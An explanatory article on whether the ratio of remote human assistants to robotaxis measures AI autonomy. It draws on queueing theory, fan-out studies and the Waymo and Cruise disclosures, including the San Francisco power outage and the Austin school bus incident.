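# Human support staff per AI system as a measure and forecast of autonomy

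## What is being counted, and what is it supposed to show?

Most AI systems that companies sell as autonomous have people supporting them. Remote assistants advise robotaxis that have stopped at a blocked road, reviewers go through posts that a content filter could not classify, and engineers check the code that software agents write. These support staff are paid to help, watch, check or correct a deployed system. Companies sometimes publish how many they have, and investors, journalists and politicians use the number to judge how well the systems work without human help.

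The best-known figure comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its February 2026 blog post, *Advice, not control*, reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The staffing ratio is the number of deployed systems per support worker on duty at one time, so a higher ratio means fewer workers per system. Waymo's figures give a ratio of about 43.

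The newsletter The AV Market Strategist, in a passage reprinted by Human Progress, concluded from Waymo's figure that the software must be handling "the vast majority of driving situations on its own". Futurism also took the figure as support for Waymo's account of who does the driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* more cautiously called it a clue to how often the cars need help. Sceptics apply the same reasoning against the companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that frequent human help, even without steering, weakens the companies' claims about autonomy. Both sides accept that the amount of human help measures autonomy, but they disagree about how much help there is.

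Autonomy here means how much of a task a system completes without human help under real working conditions. It depends on the setting, so the same car may need no help in a quiet suburb but a lot downtown. Engineers tend to avoid the word. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE International, the engineering body behind the usual zero-to-five scale of driving automation, leaves "autonomous" out of its standard because state laws, the industry and ordinary speech all use it differently.

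Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score AI systems. A leading indicator is a figure that tends to change before the thing it is used to predict, as building permits do before finished houses. A staffing ratio could describe today's autonomy well and still be a poor leading indicator if it changed only after the improvement was obvious.

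### Five kinds of support work

The robotaxi figures mostly describe people who answer requests. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how this works for Aurora's driverless trucks. When a truck meets a situation such as an unusual road closure, it alerts a specialist, who supplies the missing context. The truck's software acts on the specialist's suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. At Waymo, the exchange typically takes seconds, according to the company's reply to Senator Markey, and the assistant then returns to a general pool to take the next request from any car.

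Remote driving is a different job, in which a person at a distance steers, brakes or accelerates. In its reply to the senator, Tesla describes it as a last resort. An operator may take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive in person.

Continuous watching means following one or more systems whether or not they have asked for anything. This takes up workers' time even when nothing goes wrong, so it should add heavily to staffing. It is also the hardest kind of support to identify from outside. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that its remote staff monitor the fleet, but said in the same paragraph that they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Monitoring could therefore mean looking at a map of the whole fleet,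 or something closer to supervision. Waymo denies that its assistants watch cars at all.

Other staff check a system's output after it has finished. A moderator reviews posts that a filter has removed and restores any removed by mistake, and a programmer reads an agent's code before it is used. The system sends no request for these checks, so a count of requests would miss them.

Labelling data is the fifth kind, and the furthest from the task itself. For example, someone outlines the pedestrians in recorded video so that a later version of the software can learn from it. This is training labour, which today's ride does not need, as opposed to the operating labour that finishes the ride. The two overlap in practice. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says in its letter that driving paths its assistants have reviewed can become training data. When that happens, the same work gets a stuck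 car moving and helps make future requests less likely.

### Where assistance ends and driving begins

Nearly every robotaxi company insists that its staff assist and do not drive, a distinction that comes from SAE's standard J3016. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) quote both definitions in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. In remote assistance, which is "event-driven", a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the "dynamic driving task" in real time. SAE uses that term for controlling the vehicle's motion while observing the road and responding to what is on it.

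In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, describes a driverless car whose lane is blocked by a double-parked vehicle. The car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line, so it signals the operations centre. If the person there steers it past with a joystick, the car counts as Level 3, meaning it still depends on a human who is ready to take over. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it counts as Level 4, where the system must provide its own fallback.

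Shi and colleagues classify human input by where it enters the vehicle's software, which they divide into sensing, planning and acting. Input that feeds only sensing or planning is assistance, and input that goes straight to the controls is driving, whatever equipment the person uses. An assistant could turn a steering wheel only to show that a dark patch on the road is a shadow and safe to drive over, and that would still be assistance, provided the car treats the movement as information.

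Remote drivers and remote assistants also differ in authority. A remote driver can overrule the automated system, but the system can reject a remote assistant's advice. SAE's notes, as reproduced in FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), state that remote driving "is not driving automation". The difference affects staffing because a remote driver is occupied with one vehicle for as long as the drive lasts, while an assistant can answer and move on. However, Shi and colleagues hold that an assistant who sends a car somewhere its own software would not have gone must keep watching it there.

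Some critics dispute the distinction between driving a car remotely and advising it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that a Waymo car could be described as dropping to Level 2, ordinary driver support, for the tens of seconds it waits for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote in a letter to Waymo's chief executives that operating a vehicle and giving it specific directives can be hard to tell apart. A car that can reject advice may also still act on bad advice. A later report from the same office cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an assistant had given the car wrong information.

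Definitions also differ on how to classify remote monitoring. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) treats it as a separate category, while Shi and colleagues include it in the other two. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), defines someone who monitors the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions as performing a remote driver's role.

The SAE distinction makes clear who controls the car, but is much less informative about who solved the problem. A human assistant who draws a path around an obstruction may have done the difficult part, leaving the car to follow the path and avoid collisions. This is real automation and meets the SAE definition of Level 4. But the car did not complete the task without help, so by the definition used here, the case is evidence against the car's autonomy.

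### The argument and its three premises

The argument for using staffing as a measure of autonomy is that firms avoid paying for help they don't need. If a firm keeps paying people to help a machine, the machine probably cannot yet do that part of the work alone, and if the firm later runs more machines per worker, the machines probably need less help. Support payroll is appealing as evidence because it reflects what a company found it had to spend to serve real customers on real streets, whereas a benchmark score comes from a test that developers can prepare for.

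The number of support staff per AI system can indicate its autonomy only if the staff are there because the system needs them, the count includes everyone who helps, and counts are comparable across firms and years, and each of these conditions can fail.

The number of support staff doesn't always show how much help a system needs. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' robotaxi unit Cruise, said that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time, and that this was already low enough that there "isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reported the remark. It is a problem for the basic argument, because once help is cheap enough, a firm has little reason to remove it, even if better software could replace the staff. Vogt also thought it useful to have humans review some situations.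 Regulation can have a similar effect. According to the passage in Human Progress, Chinese authorities long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, so a ratio of three under that rule reflected the rule. Requests for help don't always show need either. Waymo's cars send requests even when the software could confidently proceed, and the company says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

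A count that leaves out relevant support staff makes the machine look more autonomous than it is. Waymo describes its remote assistants as a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet, alongside mechanics, electricians and the people who prepare cars for passengers. Most of those jobs probably don't belong in a measure of autonomy, since a taxi with a human driver needs a mechanic too. But Motional sends field staff to cars that remote help cannot free, and leaving them out would hide some of the hardest failures. A company that publishes a headline figure has already decided which jobs replace something the machine was supposed to do.

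The assumption people forget most readily is that the figures are comparable. The passage in Human Progress gives Waymo's ratio as 43, compares it with the 20 reported by the Chinese company Pony.ai, and concludes that Waymo is well ahead. That may be true, but the comparison assumes that a Pony.ai "remote operator" and a Waymo assistant do the same job, and that both firms count vehicles the same way. Waymo's 3,000 is its whole fleet, including any parked cars. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that companies' figures for remote help are not comparable because nobody has standardised them. This argument was convenient for May Mobility, which was declining to give its own figures, but it is still a good one. The weaknesses that remote assistants cover for also change over time. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual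 stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now.

Counting staff the machine does not need makes it look less autonomous than it is, and leaving out people who help it makes it look more autonomous than it is. A single ratio can contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### Four different quantities

Even with all three premises in place, "how many people does it take?" has several answers. In late 2023, for example, four answers for Cruise became public within days. Gizmodo collected three from Vogt and a company spokesperson. The fourth, the total workforce per car, came from the New York Times, as quoted on the Italian mailing list Nexa (2023).

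| Quantity | Cruise, late 2023 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per worker on duty | 15 to 20 | Assistants needed at their desks at one time |
| Workers employed per vehicle | 1.5 | Payroll of the whole operation |
| Human minutes per task | 2–4% of time on the road, or 24 to 48 seconds of a twenty-minute ride | Human attention the work uses up |
| Requests per mile | One every 4 to 5 miles (the company); one every 2.5 to 5 (the Times) | How often a car opens a session |

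People can cite whichever row supports their argument. *Life in the Fast Lane*, from the transit workers' union ATU, cited the figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle and used the phrase "smoke and mirrors". Vogt cited the 2 to 4% figure. He also objected, according to Teslarati, that the Times's mileage figure measured how often cars initiated a session rather than how often a person had to help.

The figures are consistent. Covering one desk around the clock takes about 4.2 people working forty-hour weeks. If Cruise staffed every hour of the week at one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, it would have employed between 0.2 and 0.3 assistants per car. The rest of the 1.5 staff per car would have been doing other jobs.

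The four measures can also change independently. As software learns to handle the easy cases, it sends fewer requests, but the remaining ones may take longer to resolve, so requests per mile can fall while human minutes barely change. Better screens and tools reduce the minutes without changing the number of requests. Extending service through the night adds to the payroll without changing how many cars each assistant covers during a shift.

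The time people spend helping AI systems does not determine how many workers are on duty. If people were helping each Cruise car 2 to 4% of the time, an assistant who was busy every minute of a shift could have covered 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20.

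## How does a machine's need for help turn into a number of staff?

Cruise probably needed the extra assistants because requests come at random, and a company that wants to answer them quickly must keep people standing by. Working out the staff for a fleet therefore means first finding how many machines one person could look after with no idle time, then adding enough people to keep waits short.

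### How many machines can one person look after?

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. A robot left alone usually works well for a while and then gets worse, for example when it reaches an obstacle and stops. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then takes to get it working again.

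Together these make up one cycle. The fraction of the cycle that the person spends on the robot is the robot's attention demand, and fan-out is one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so its fan-out is 10. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so one person can drive only one. Fan-out is an imperfect measure of autonomy because it can rise even when the robot has not improved. Better software that doubles the robot's neglect time to 18 minutes raises its fan-out to 19, but so does a better screen that halves the interaction time to 30 seconds.

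Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation and deciding what it should do, as well as giving the command. Choosing a robot and understanding its situation both take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. A fan-out calculated from one robot is therefore likely to be too high for someone looking after twenty.

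In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Eight people raced one another for cash prizes, each with 18 robots, more than the researchers thought anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress. The simplest robots, which drove straight at their goal and stopped at the first obstacle, had an average fan-out of 1.46. Robots that bounced off obstacles and kept trying averaged 2.94, and the most capable, which planned a path around nearby obstacles, averaged 5.11.

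All three types had the same controls, so interaction time should have been about the same for each. The researchers could not time people's thinking, so they calculated interaction time from fan-out and from how long robots stayed active between commands. The results for the three types did not differ significantly, which indirectly supports the formula and suggests that the planners' higher fan-out came from their greater autonomy.

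Other changes had effects just as large. When Olsen and Wood reduced the density of obstacles from 35% to 22%, fan-out for the planning robots rose from 5.11 to 9.09. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll around the maze, cut it to 3.97. Halving the speed of the simple robots raised their fan-out from 1.21 to 2.54, because a slower robot takes longer to run into something. Likewise, if cars need help once every so many miles, a slower fleet sends fewer requests per hour and needs fewer people to answer them.

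The average fan-outs Olsen and Wood measured ranged from 0.89 to 9.09, so their experiments don't establish a single human limit. Some later work nevertheless credits them with finding a limit of about eight robots per person. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), for instance, describes a "plateau of about 8 robots", after which returns diminish. The original paper reports no such measurement. It uses a sketch of a plateau to explain one possible way of measuring fan-out, which Olsen and Wood rejected because it would take too many trials with each number of robots.

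Planning also raised fan-out in a search task described in *Plan or not* (2014). Nineteen student volunteers each worked with one simulated robot for 20 minutes, reporting casualties in the rooms of an office building and solving visual puzzles in their spare moments. Some of the robots waited for an instruction after every action. The others could plan, and took their own next step if the volunteer did not respond within ten seconds. Fan-out was 1.66 without planning and 2.30 with it. Because each volunteer had only one robot, fan-out was calculated from the share of time they gave it, which works out at about 60% without planning and 43% with it.

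The volunteers gave the planning robot more than two-fifths of their time, even though it could have done the whole search alone. It would have searched less well without them, because only they knew which doors might be blocked. Olsen and Wood saw something similar when they first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they failed. The times they measured were far too long, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to cope. How much help people give a machine therefore depends partly on how much they trust it and how well they want the job done.

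A person can also direct many more machines by commanding them in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a military field experiment in November 2021 in which one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles by giving high-level orders to the swarm. Robotaxis are harder to command in groups because each has its own passenger and destination. A high ratio of vehicles to operators may also be unsafe when the job is to watch vehicles for trouble. *What is worse than a back seat driver* notes that some commercial plans have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles, and warns that divided attention and communication delays make it harder to step in on time.

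### From one person to a pool

Fan-out describes one person with a fixed set of machines, but Waymo's assistants work as a pool that serves the whole fleet. The useful quantity for a pool is the offered load, *a*, which is the average number of workers busy at once. It equals the number of cars times the requests each sends per hour times the length of a request in hours.

Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes one minute. Each car then needs a person for one minute in every sixty, so the fan-out is 60. For a fleet of 100 cars, *a* is 100/60, or 1.67. Two workers could keep up on average, but about three-quarters of requests would have to wait, because requests bunch together by chance.

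The company therefore needs a margin, and a standard piece of queueing theory gives its approximate size. If cars run into trouble independently, the number needing help at any moment varies around *a*, with a typical spread (the standard deviation) of √*a*. The square-root rule adds a multiple of that spread to the average:

staff ≈ *a* + *b*√*a*

A larger *b* means a smaller share of requests have to wait. At *b* = 2, roughly 2 to 3% of requests wait in a large fleet. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when requests arrive one at a time.

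For the 100 cars, the rule gives 1.67 + 2 × 1.29 = 4.25, which rounds up to 5 workers, or 20 cars per worker. For 3,000 of the same cars, *a* is 50 and the rule gives 50 + 2 × 7.07 = 64.1, which rounds up to 65 workers, or about 46 cars per worker.

The ratio has more than doubled, but the cars are no more autonomous. Each car requests help as often as before, and each request takes as long to handle. The ratio rose because workers in the larger fleet spend less time idle. Thirty times as many cars need thirty times as many busy workers, but only about five and a half times as many spare ones. Workers are therefore busy 77% of the time in the large fleet, compared with a third of the time in the small one.

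The rule is rough for small fleets, where a fraction of a person makes a big difference. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, gives a more exact answer. In the form set out by Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, the chance that a request must wait when *N* workers are on duty is:

P(wait) = X / (S + X)

Here X is (*a*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*), and S is the sum of *a*^*i* / *i*! for every whole number *i* from 0 to *N* − 1. With 100 cars and 5 workers, X is 0.161 and S is 5.149, so 3.0% of requests wait. The table applies both formulas to fleets of different sizes, with the same cars throughout.

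| Cars | Offered load | Workers, by the rule with *b* = 2 | Cars per worker | Requests that wait, by Erlang C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.67 | 5 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 25 | 40 | 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 65 | 46 | 2.7% |

The rule fails for ten cars, where one request in six would wait. A second worker reduces that to about 1% but halves the ratio to five cars per worker. Even with 100 cars, removing one of the five workers raises the share of requests that wait from 3% to 10%. A pilot with a few cars will have a low ratio almost regardless of how good its software is, because it needs at least one person on duty.

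To nearly match the large fleet's staffing ratio, the 100-car fleet would have to run with two workers, or 50 cars per worker. Under Erlang C, two workers could keep the share of requests that wait at 3% only if each car sent a request about once every 6.4 hours. The 3,000-car fleet has nearly the same ratio with each car needing help every hour.

Splitting a pool has the opposite effect to growing it. If the company divided its 3,000 cars among 30 cities and gave each city its own team, it would need 150 workers instead of 65. The speed of service affects staffing less once the fleet is large. Raising *b* from 2 to 3, which makes waits much rarer, adds only seven workers to the 65.

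### Requests that arrive together

The square-root rule assumes that cars run into trouble independently, but a closed road or broken traffic lights can stop several at once. Some systems would also produce work in batches by design.

Daw and colleagues studied a proposal in which a car that detects an uncertain situation ahead gets help before reaching it. Software simulates many ways the next moments could unfold and sends each one to a remote worker, who chooses what the car should do in that case, so that the car has an answer ready. Larger batches of simulations are safer because they cover more possibilities and let several people judge the same one, but a single car may then need hundreds of people at once.

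In one model of remote support, staff grows in direct proportion to the size of the batches of requests, but more slowly than the total number of requests. An estimate for supporting all the traffic in large American cities at the busiest hour puts the staff for Los Angeles at only 1.8 times that for Minneapolis, though Los Angeles has 2.1 times the annual mileage. With about 500 requests in a batch, and cars that had trouble only once in about 5,200 miles, a taxi fleet would need roughly 1,000 cars before remote support was sure to take no more people than putting a driver in every car.

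Daw and colleagues' approximation also shows how bunching affects staffing when the total amount of work stays the same. For batches of *n* jobs, the number of staff needed is about *nr* + *b*√(*n*(*n* + 1)*r*/2), where *r* is the number of batches that arrive in the time one job takes. Suppose the 3,000 cars send as many requests as before, but in groups of ten. The average load is still 50, but the company now needs 84 workers instead of 65, and the number of cars per worker falls from 46 to 36. Daw and colleagues offer the approximation as a guide to intuition and warn that it becomes less reliable as requests become rarer.

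Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself and requested help once every 397 hours, with each request taking five minutes of an operator's time. That total includes operators who are off duty. With about 12 million vehicles on the road at an average moment, about 2,500 operators would be busy.

The estimate depends heavily on the request rate, which comes from Waymo's disengagements in California in 2018. Disengagements are a doubtful substitute for requests because they record a human driver taking over from a system under test, whereas a driverless car may ask for advice in many situations where a test driver would have let it carry on. Five minutes in 397 hours is 0.02% of the time, far below Cruise's 2 to 4%. At Cruise's rate, the same 12 million vehicles would keep between 240,000 and 480,000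 people busy. The estimates from Daw and colleagues have the same weakness. Their figure of 5,200 miles comes from Cruise's disengagements in 2018, but five years later Cruise reported one remote assistance session every four to five miles.

Goodall also considers what would happen if the authorities locked down a city, for instance by marking its roads as closed on the digital maps the cars rely on. Boston has about 147,000 vehicles on the road on average. At one request per 397 hours, they would normally keep about 31 operators busy, and the square-root rule would give a staff of 42, or 3,500 cars per worker. If all 147,000 needed a remote driver at the same time, there would not be enough operators in the whole country. A company can therefore staff its fleet sensibly for normal conditions, report a very high ratio of cars to workers, and still be unable to help most of its cars when something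 stops them all.

### What a ratio reveals about the need for help

Outsiders usually have to work backward, using a published ratio to estimate how much help the machines need. If each worker helps one car at a time and requests are not piling up, the ratio sets an upper limit, because the cars cannot use more help than the workers on duty have time to give. That limit is 1.3 minutes per car per hour at 46 cars per worker, and three minutes at 20 cars per worker. The true figure in the worked example was one minute in both cases, so the limit is much closer to the true figure for the large fleet, whose workers have less idle time. The ratio does not set a lower limit, because a company can always have more people on duty than it needs.

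The ceiling also depends on which cars are in the count. A parked car needs no help with driving, so including parked cars raises the number of cars per staff member and lowers the apparent need for help. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated Dutch freight trucks that remote drivers would control for the whole of every trip. Even though the trucks had no autonomy, one driver could cover at least 1.7 of them without causing delays, and as many as 2.5 if the company accepted a small delay, because trucks stand still while people load and unload them.

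Someone who knows the size of the fleet, the number of workers on duty and how quickly they answer can estimate the load itself, not just a ceiling on it, by solving the square-root rule for *a*. For 3,000 cars, 65 workers and *b* = 2, *a* is about 51, or roughly one minute of help per car per hour. But a car would create the same load by sending a one-minute request every hour, a ten-second request every ten minutes or a six-minute request every six hours. Most people would call the car that runs alone for six hours more autonomous than the one that needs help every ten minutes.

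The number of staff needed also depends on how a company directs them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for deciding which of 100 simulated robots should get human help. The best rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. It generally sent people to stuck robots first, then to those whose next action was most uncertain. Part of the gain probably came from learning, since the robots' software trained on the help it received. In a real fleet, it would be hard to tell from the ratio of staff to robots how much of such a gain came from better software and how much from better use of staff.

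Changes within one company are easier to interpret than differences between companies, provided the company counts cars and workers the same way each time. The comparison still has to allow for growth, because in the worked example, going from 1,000 to 3,000 cars raises the ratio from 40 to 46 with no improvement in the software. Only a ratio above 46 would suggest that the cars needed less help or that workers were handling requests faster. If the company tripled its fleet and the ratio stayed at 40, it would have 75 workers on duty. With the same standard of service, that implies a load of about 60, so each car would be taking up nearly a fifth more human time.

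## What have robotaxi companies disclosed, and what can be worked out from it?

A company's staffing ratio is easiest to interpret beside an earlier one from the same company, but few robotaxi companies have published even one. Waymo's February 2026 disclosure is the most useful so far because the company reported its staffing along with its fleet's size and workload. Understanding AI noted that Waymo had previously kept such numbers confidential.

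### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo reported 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. It also reported that the cars drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives some outside support for the fleet size. It mentions a December 2025 recall to update the software of 3,067 Waymo vehicles.

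A week has 168 hours, so 70 assistants on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 assistant-hours. Dividing the weekly miles by that total gives about 340 miles per assistant-hour. Dividing the total by the number of weekly rides gives about 1.8 minutes of assistant time per ride.

Cars carrying passengers receive less than 1.8 minutes of help per ride. That figure counts every minute of assistants' shifts as time spent helping, and it includes help given to cars driving empty. Some of the 70 assistants also do work that has little to do with driving. For example, members of the Event Response Team deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect data for regulators. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, assistants also check whether cars are empty or clean.

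The 70 don't appear to include everyone who supports the cars. In a January 2026 filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes a Rider Support team that contacts passengers when something interrupts a trip, incident managers who work around the clock, and more than 100 experts on call. Workers are also needed to collect cars that cannot drive away.

Waymo must employ several times 70 assistants, because they work in shifts. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 employees working 40 hours each. That is about 10 cars per assistant employed, compared with 43 per assistant on duty, and someone who wanted to show that Waymo is labour-intensive could fairly quote the lower figure. The working patterns that other companies described in their letters to the senator give similar totals. Aurora's assistants alternate between three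 and four 12-hour shifts a week, an average of 42 hours, which would reduce the total to 280. May Mobility's assistants actively work for just under seven hours of each shift, so at five shifts a week the total would be about 340. None of these totals allows for holidays, sickness or the retraining that Waymo requires every six months.

The figure of 43 cars per assistant also includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo has not said how many are on the road at once, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. If cars in service average 15 mph, including stops, driving 4 million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours. That would put about 1,590 cars on the road on average, or 23 per assistant. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed, ranging from 34 cars per assistant at 10 mph to 17 at 20 mph. Across that range, the assistants' time on duty is 3 to 6% of the cars' driving time.

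It is much harder to work out from Waymo's figures how often a car sends a request, because the company says only that an exchange typically lasts seconds. If each exchange occupied an assistant for 30 seconds, the 1.8 minutes of assistant time per ride would be enough for about 3.5 requests. Since the fleet drives about 10 miles per ride, that would be about one request every three miles. If exchanges lasted 15 seconds, there could be twice as many requests. The real rate could also be far lower if assistants spend most of their shifts waiting.

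Waymo has grown since February, but its count of assistants from that month appears to be the latest it has published. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reported a goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

At February's ratio, Waymo would need about 93 assistants on duty for 4,000 cars and 467 for 20,000. But assistants in a larger pool spend less time idle. With *b* = 2 and no change in how much help each car needs, the square-root rule gives about 406 assistants for 20,000 cars, or 49 cars each. If Waymo reaches that size and reports 50 cars per assistant, growth alone could explain the increase. A ratio of 80 would be hard to explain unless the cars were sending fewer requests, assistants were handling them faster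 or Waymo had accepted longer waits.

### Does a request mean that the car needed help?

Knowing how often vehicles request help would answer some of the questions that staffing figures leave open, but Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, because many requests are precautionary and the software resolves most of them without help.

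This is a reasonable objection to a raw count of requests. Questions about a dirty seat and a blocked street each count as one request, though only the second concerns driving. A developer may also want the software to send requests early, as the car approaches a possible problem, so that the answer can arrive before the car has to stop. Such a car would send more requests than one that waited until it was stuck, but it would probably give passengers a better ride.

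But Waymo also reports in the same letter that continuous improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and it expects this to continue and its staffing to change accordingly. If better software does reduce requests per mile, the request rate is some indication of how good the software is, at least within one company that keeps its rules for sending requests the same.

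A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that Waymo's cars can be delayed when many of them ask for human help at once. The outage affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests caused a backlog and delays. In a later filing with the California commission, Waymo was more explicit about the cause, explaining that once a car has asked for confirmation, it waits until an assistant has dealt with the request.

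This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes later.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty that evening, as it did two months later, and each confirmation took 30 seconds. They could have answered about 140 requests a minute for the whole company. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time in the affected area. If all of them had been there at once, each could have received an answer only about once every six minutes, even if no Waymo car elsewhere needed one.

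Those 829 cars had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo pointed out that the total may include cars held up by congestion or other drivers. Waymo also reported that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and that staff had to retrieve it after the rest. The 96% is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because it would include a car that waited ten minutes for an assistant's confirmation and then drove off.

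The outage therefore contradicts Waymo's argument for at least one kind of request. The software could probably have taken many of the waiting cars through safely, since it had already crossed thousands of dark signals, but Waymo had set it to wait for a reply. A car that waited for a person did not finish the job alone, even if it could have. Several of the companies' assurances that their vehicles are safe without remote help have the same problem. Interiano explains that if no specialist answers an Aurora truck, it will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This protects other road users but does not deliver the freight.

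Waymo has since introduced alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole district as having lost power. Cars given this context should send fewer requests, which would save labour because one message to every car replaces hundreds of separate answers. But the cars would still depend on outside information, so the fall in requests would overstate how much better they had become at recognising a power cut by themselves.

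In Austin on 12 January 2026, one wrong answer from a remote assistant led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB, the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

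A count of requests would treat this exchange the same as a question about a dirty seat, even though the car had stopped correctly and moved off after receiving a wrong answer. It might eventually have moved anyway, but the request was plainly not a formality. The incident also shows a limit of handling time as a measure, because a quick answer can be wrong.

A more informative figure would count only the requests where the car waited for an answer or the answer changed what the car did. Senator Markey requested a similar figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input altered a vehicle's driving plan, but Waymo withheld that too.

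Staffing figures partly avoid the problem with raw counts of requests, because a request that the software resolves before an assistant looks at it adds to the count but takes no staff time. Unnecessary requests that assistants do answer still increase the number of staff needed, and the staffing figure doesn't distinguish them from requests that got a stranded car moving.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise's figures are older but more complete, and they include two correct staffing ratios that differ by a factor of 22 to 30. The New York Times's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle means 150 employees per 100 cars. The company's figure of one remote assistant per 15 to 20 vehicles means five to seven assistants on duty at a time per 100 cars. Shift work accounts for a factor of about four, and employees who were not remote assistants account for the remaining factor of five to seven.

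Cruise's other two figures, one session every four to five miles and help 2 to 4% of the time, can be used to estimate how long a typical session lasted. At an average of 15 mph, a car covers four to five miles in 16 to 20 minutes, so each session would have lasted about 20 to 50 seconds. An assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would have been busy about 30 to 80% of the time.

Waymo's ratio of 43 is two to three times Cruise's, which suggests that a Waymo car in 2026 needed much less help than a Cruise car in 2023, but these estimates make that less certain. Waymo's assistants were on duty for the equivalent of 3 to 6% of the fleet's driving time. If they were as busy as Cruise's, the cars were receiving help for roughly 1 to 5% of that time, a range that includes all of Cruise's 2 to 4%. Waymo's cars may well have been much more capable, but its staffing figures do not show that they needed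 less help.

The arithmetic supports Kyle Vogt's view that reducing remote assistance further would have saved little. One assistant for every 15 to 20 cars already removes 93 to 95% of the labour of having a human driver in every car. Doubling the number of cars per assistant would remove only another 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. A company in that position may sensibly assign its engineers to safety or to opening new cities, and its ratio of cars to assistants could then stay level for years while the software improved.

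Cruise did not operate long enough to show whether its ratio would rise. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the vehicle over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and Vogt resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

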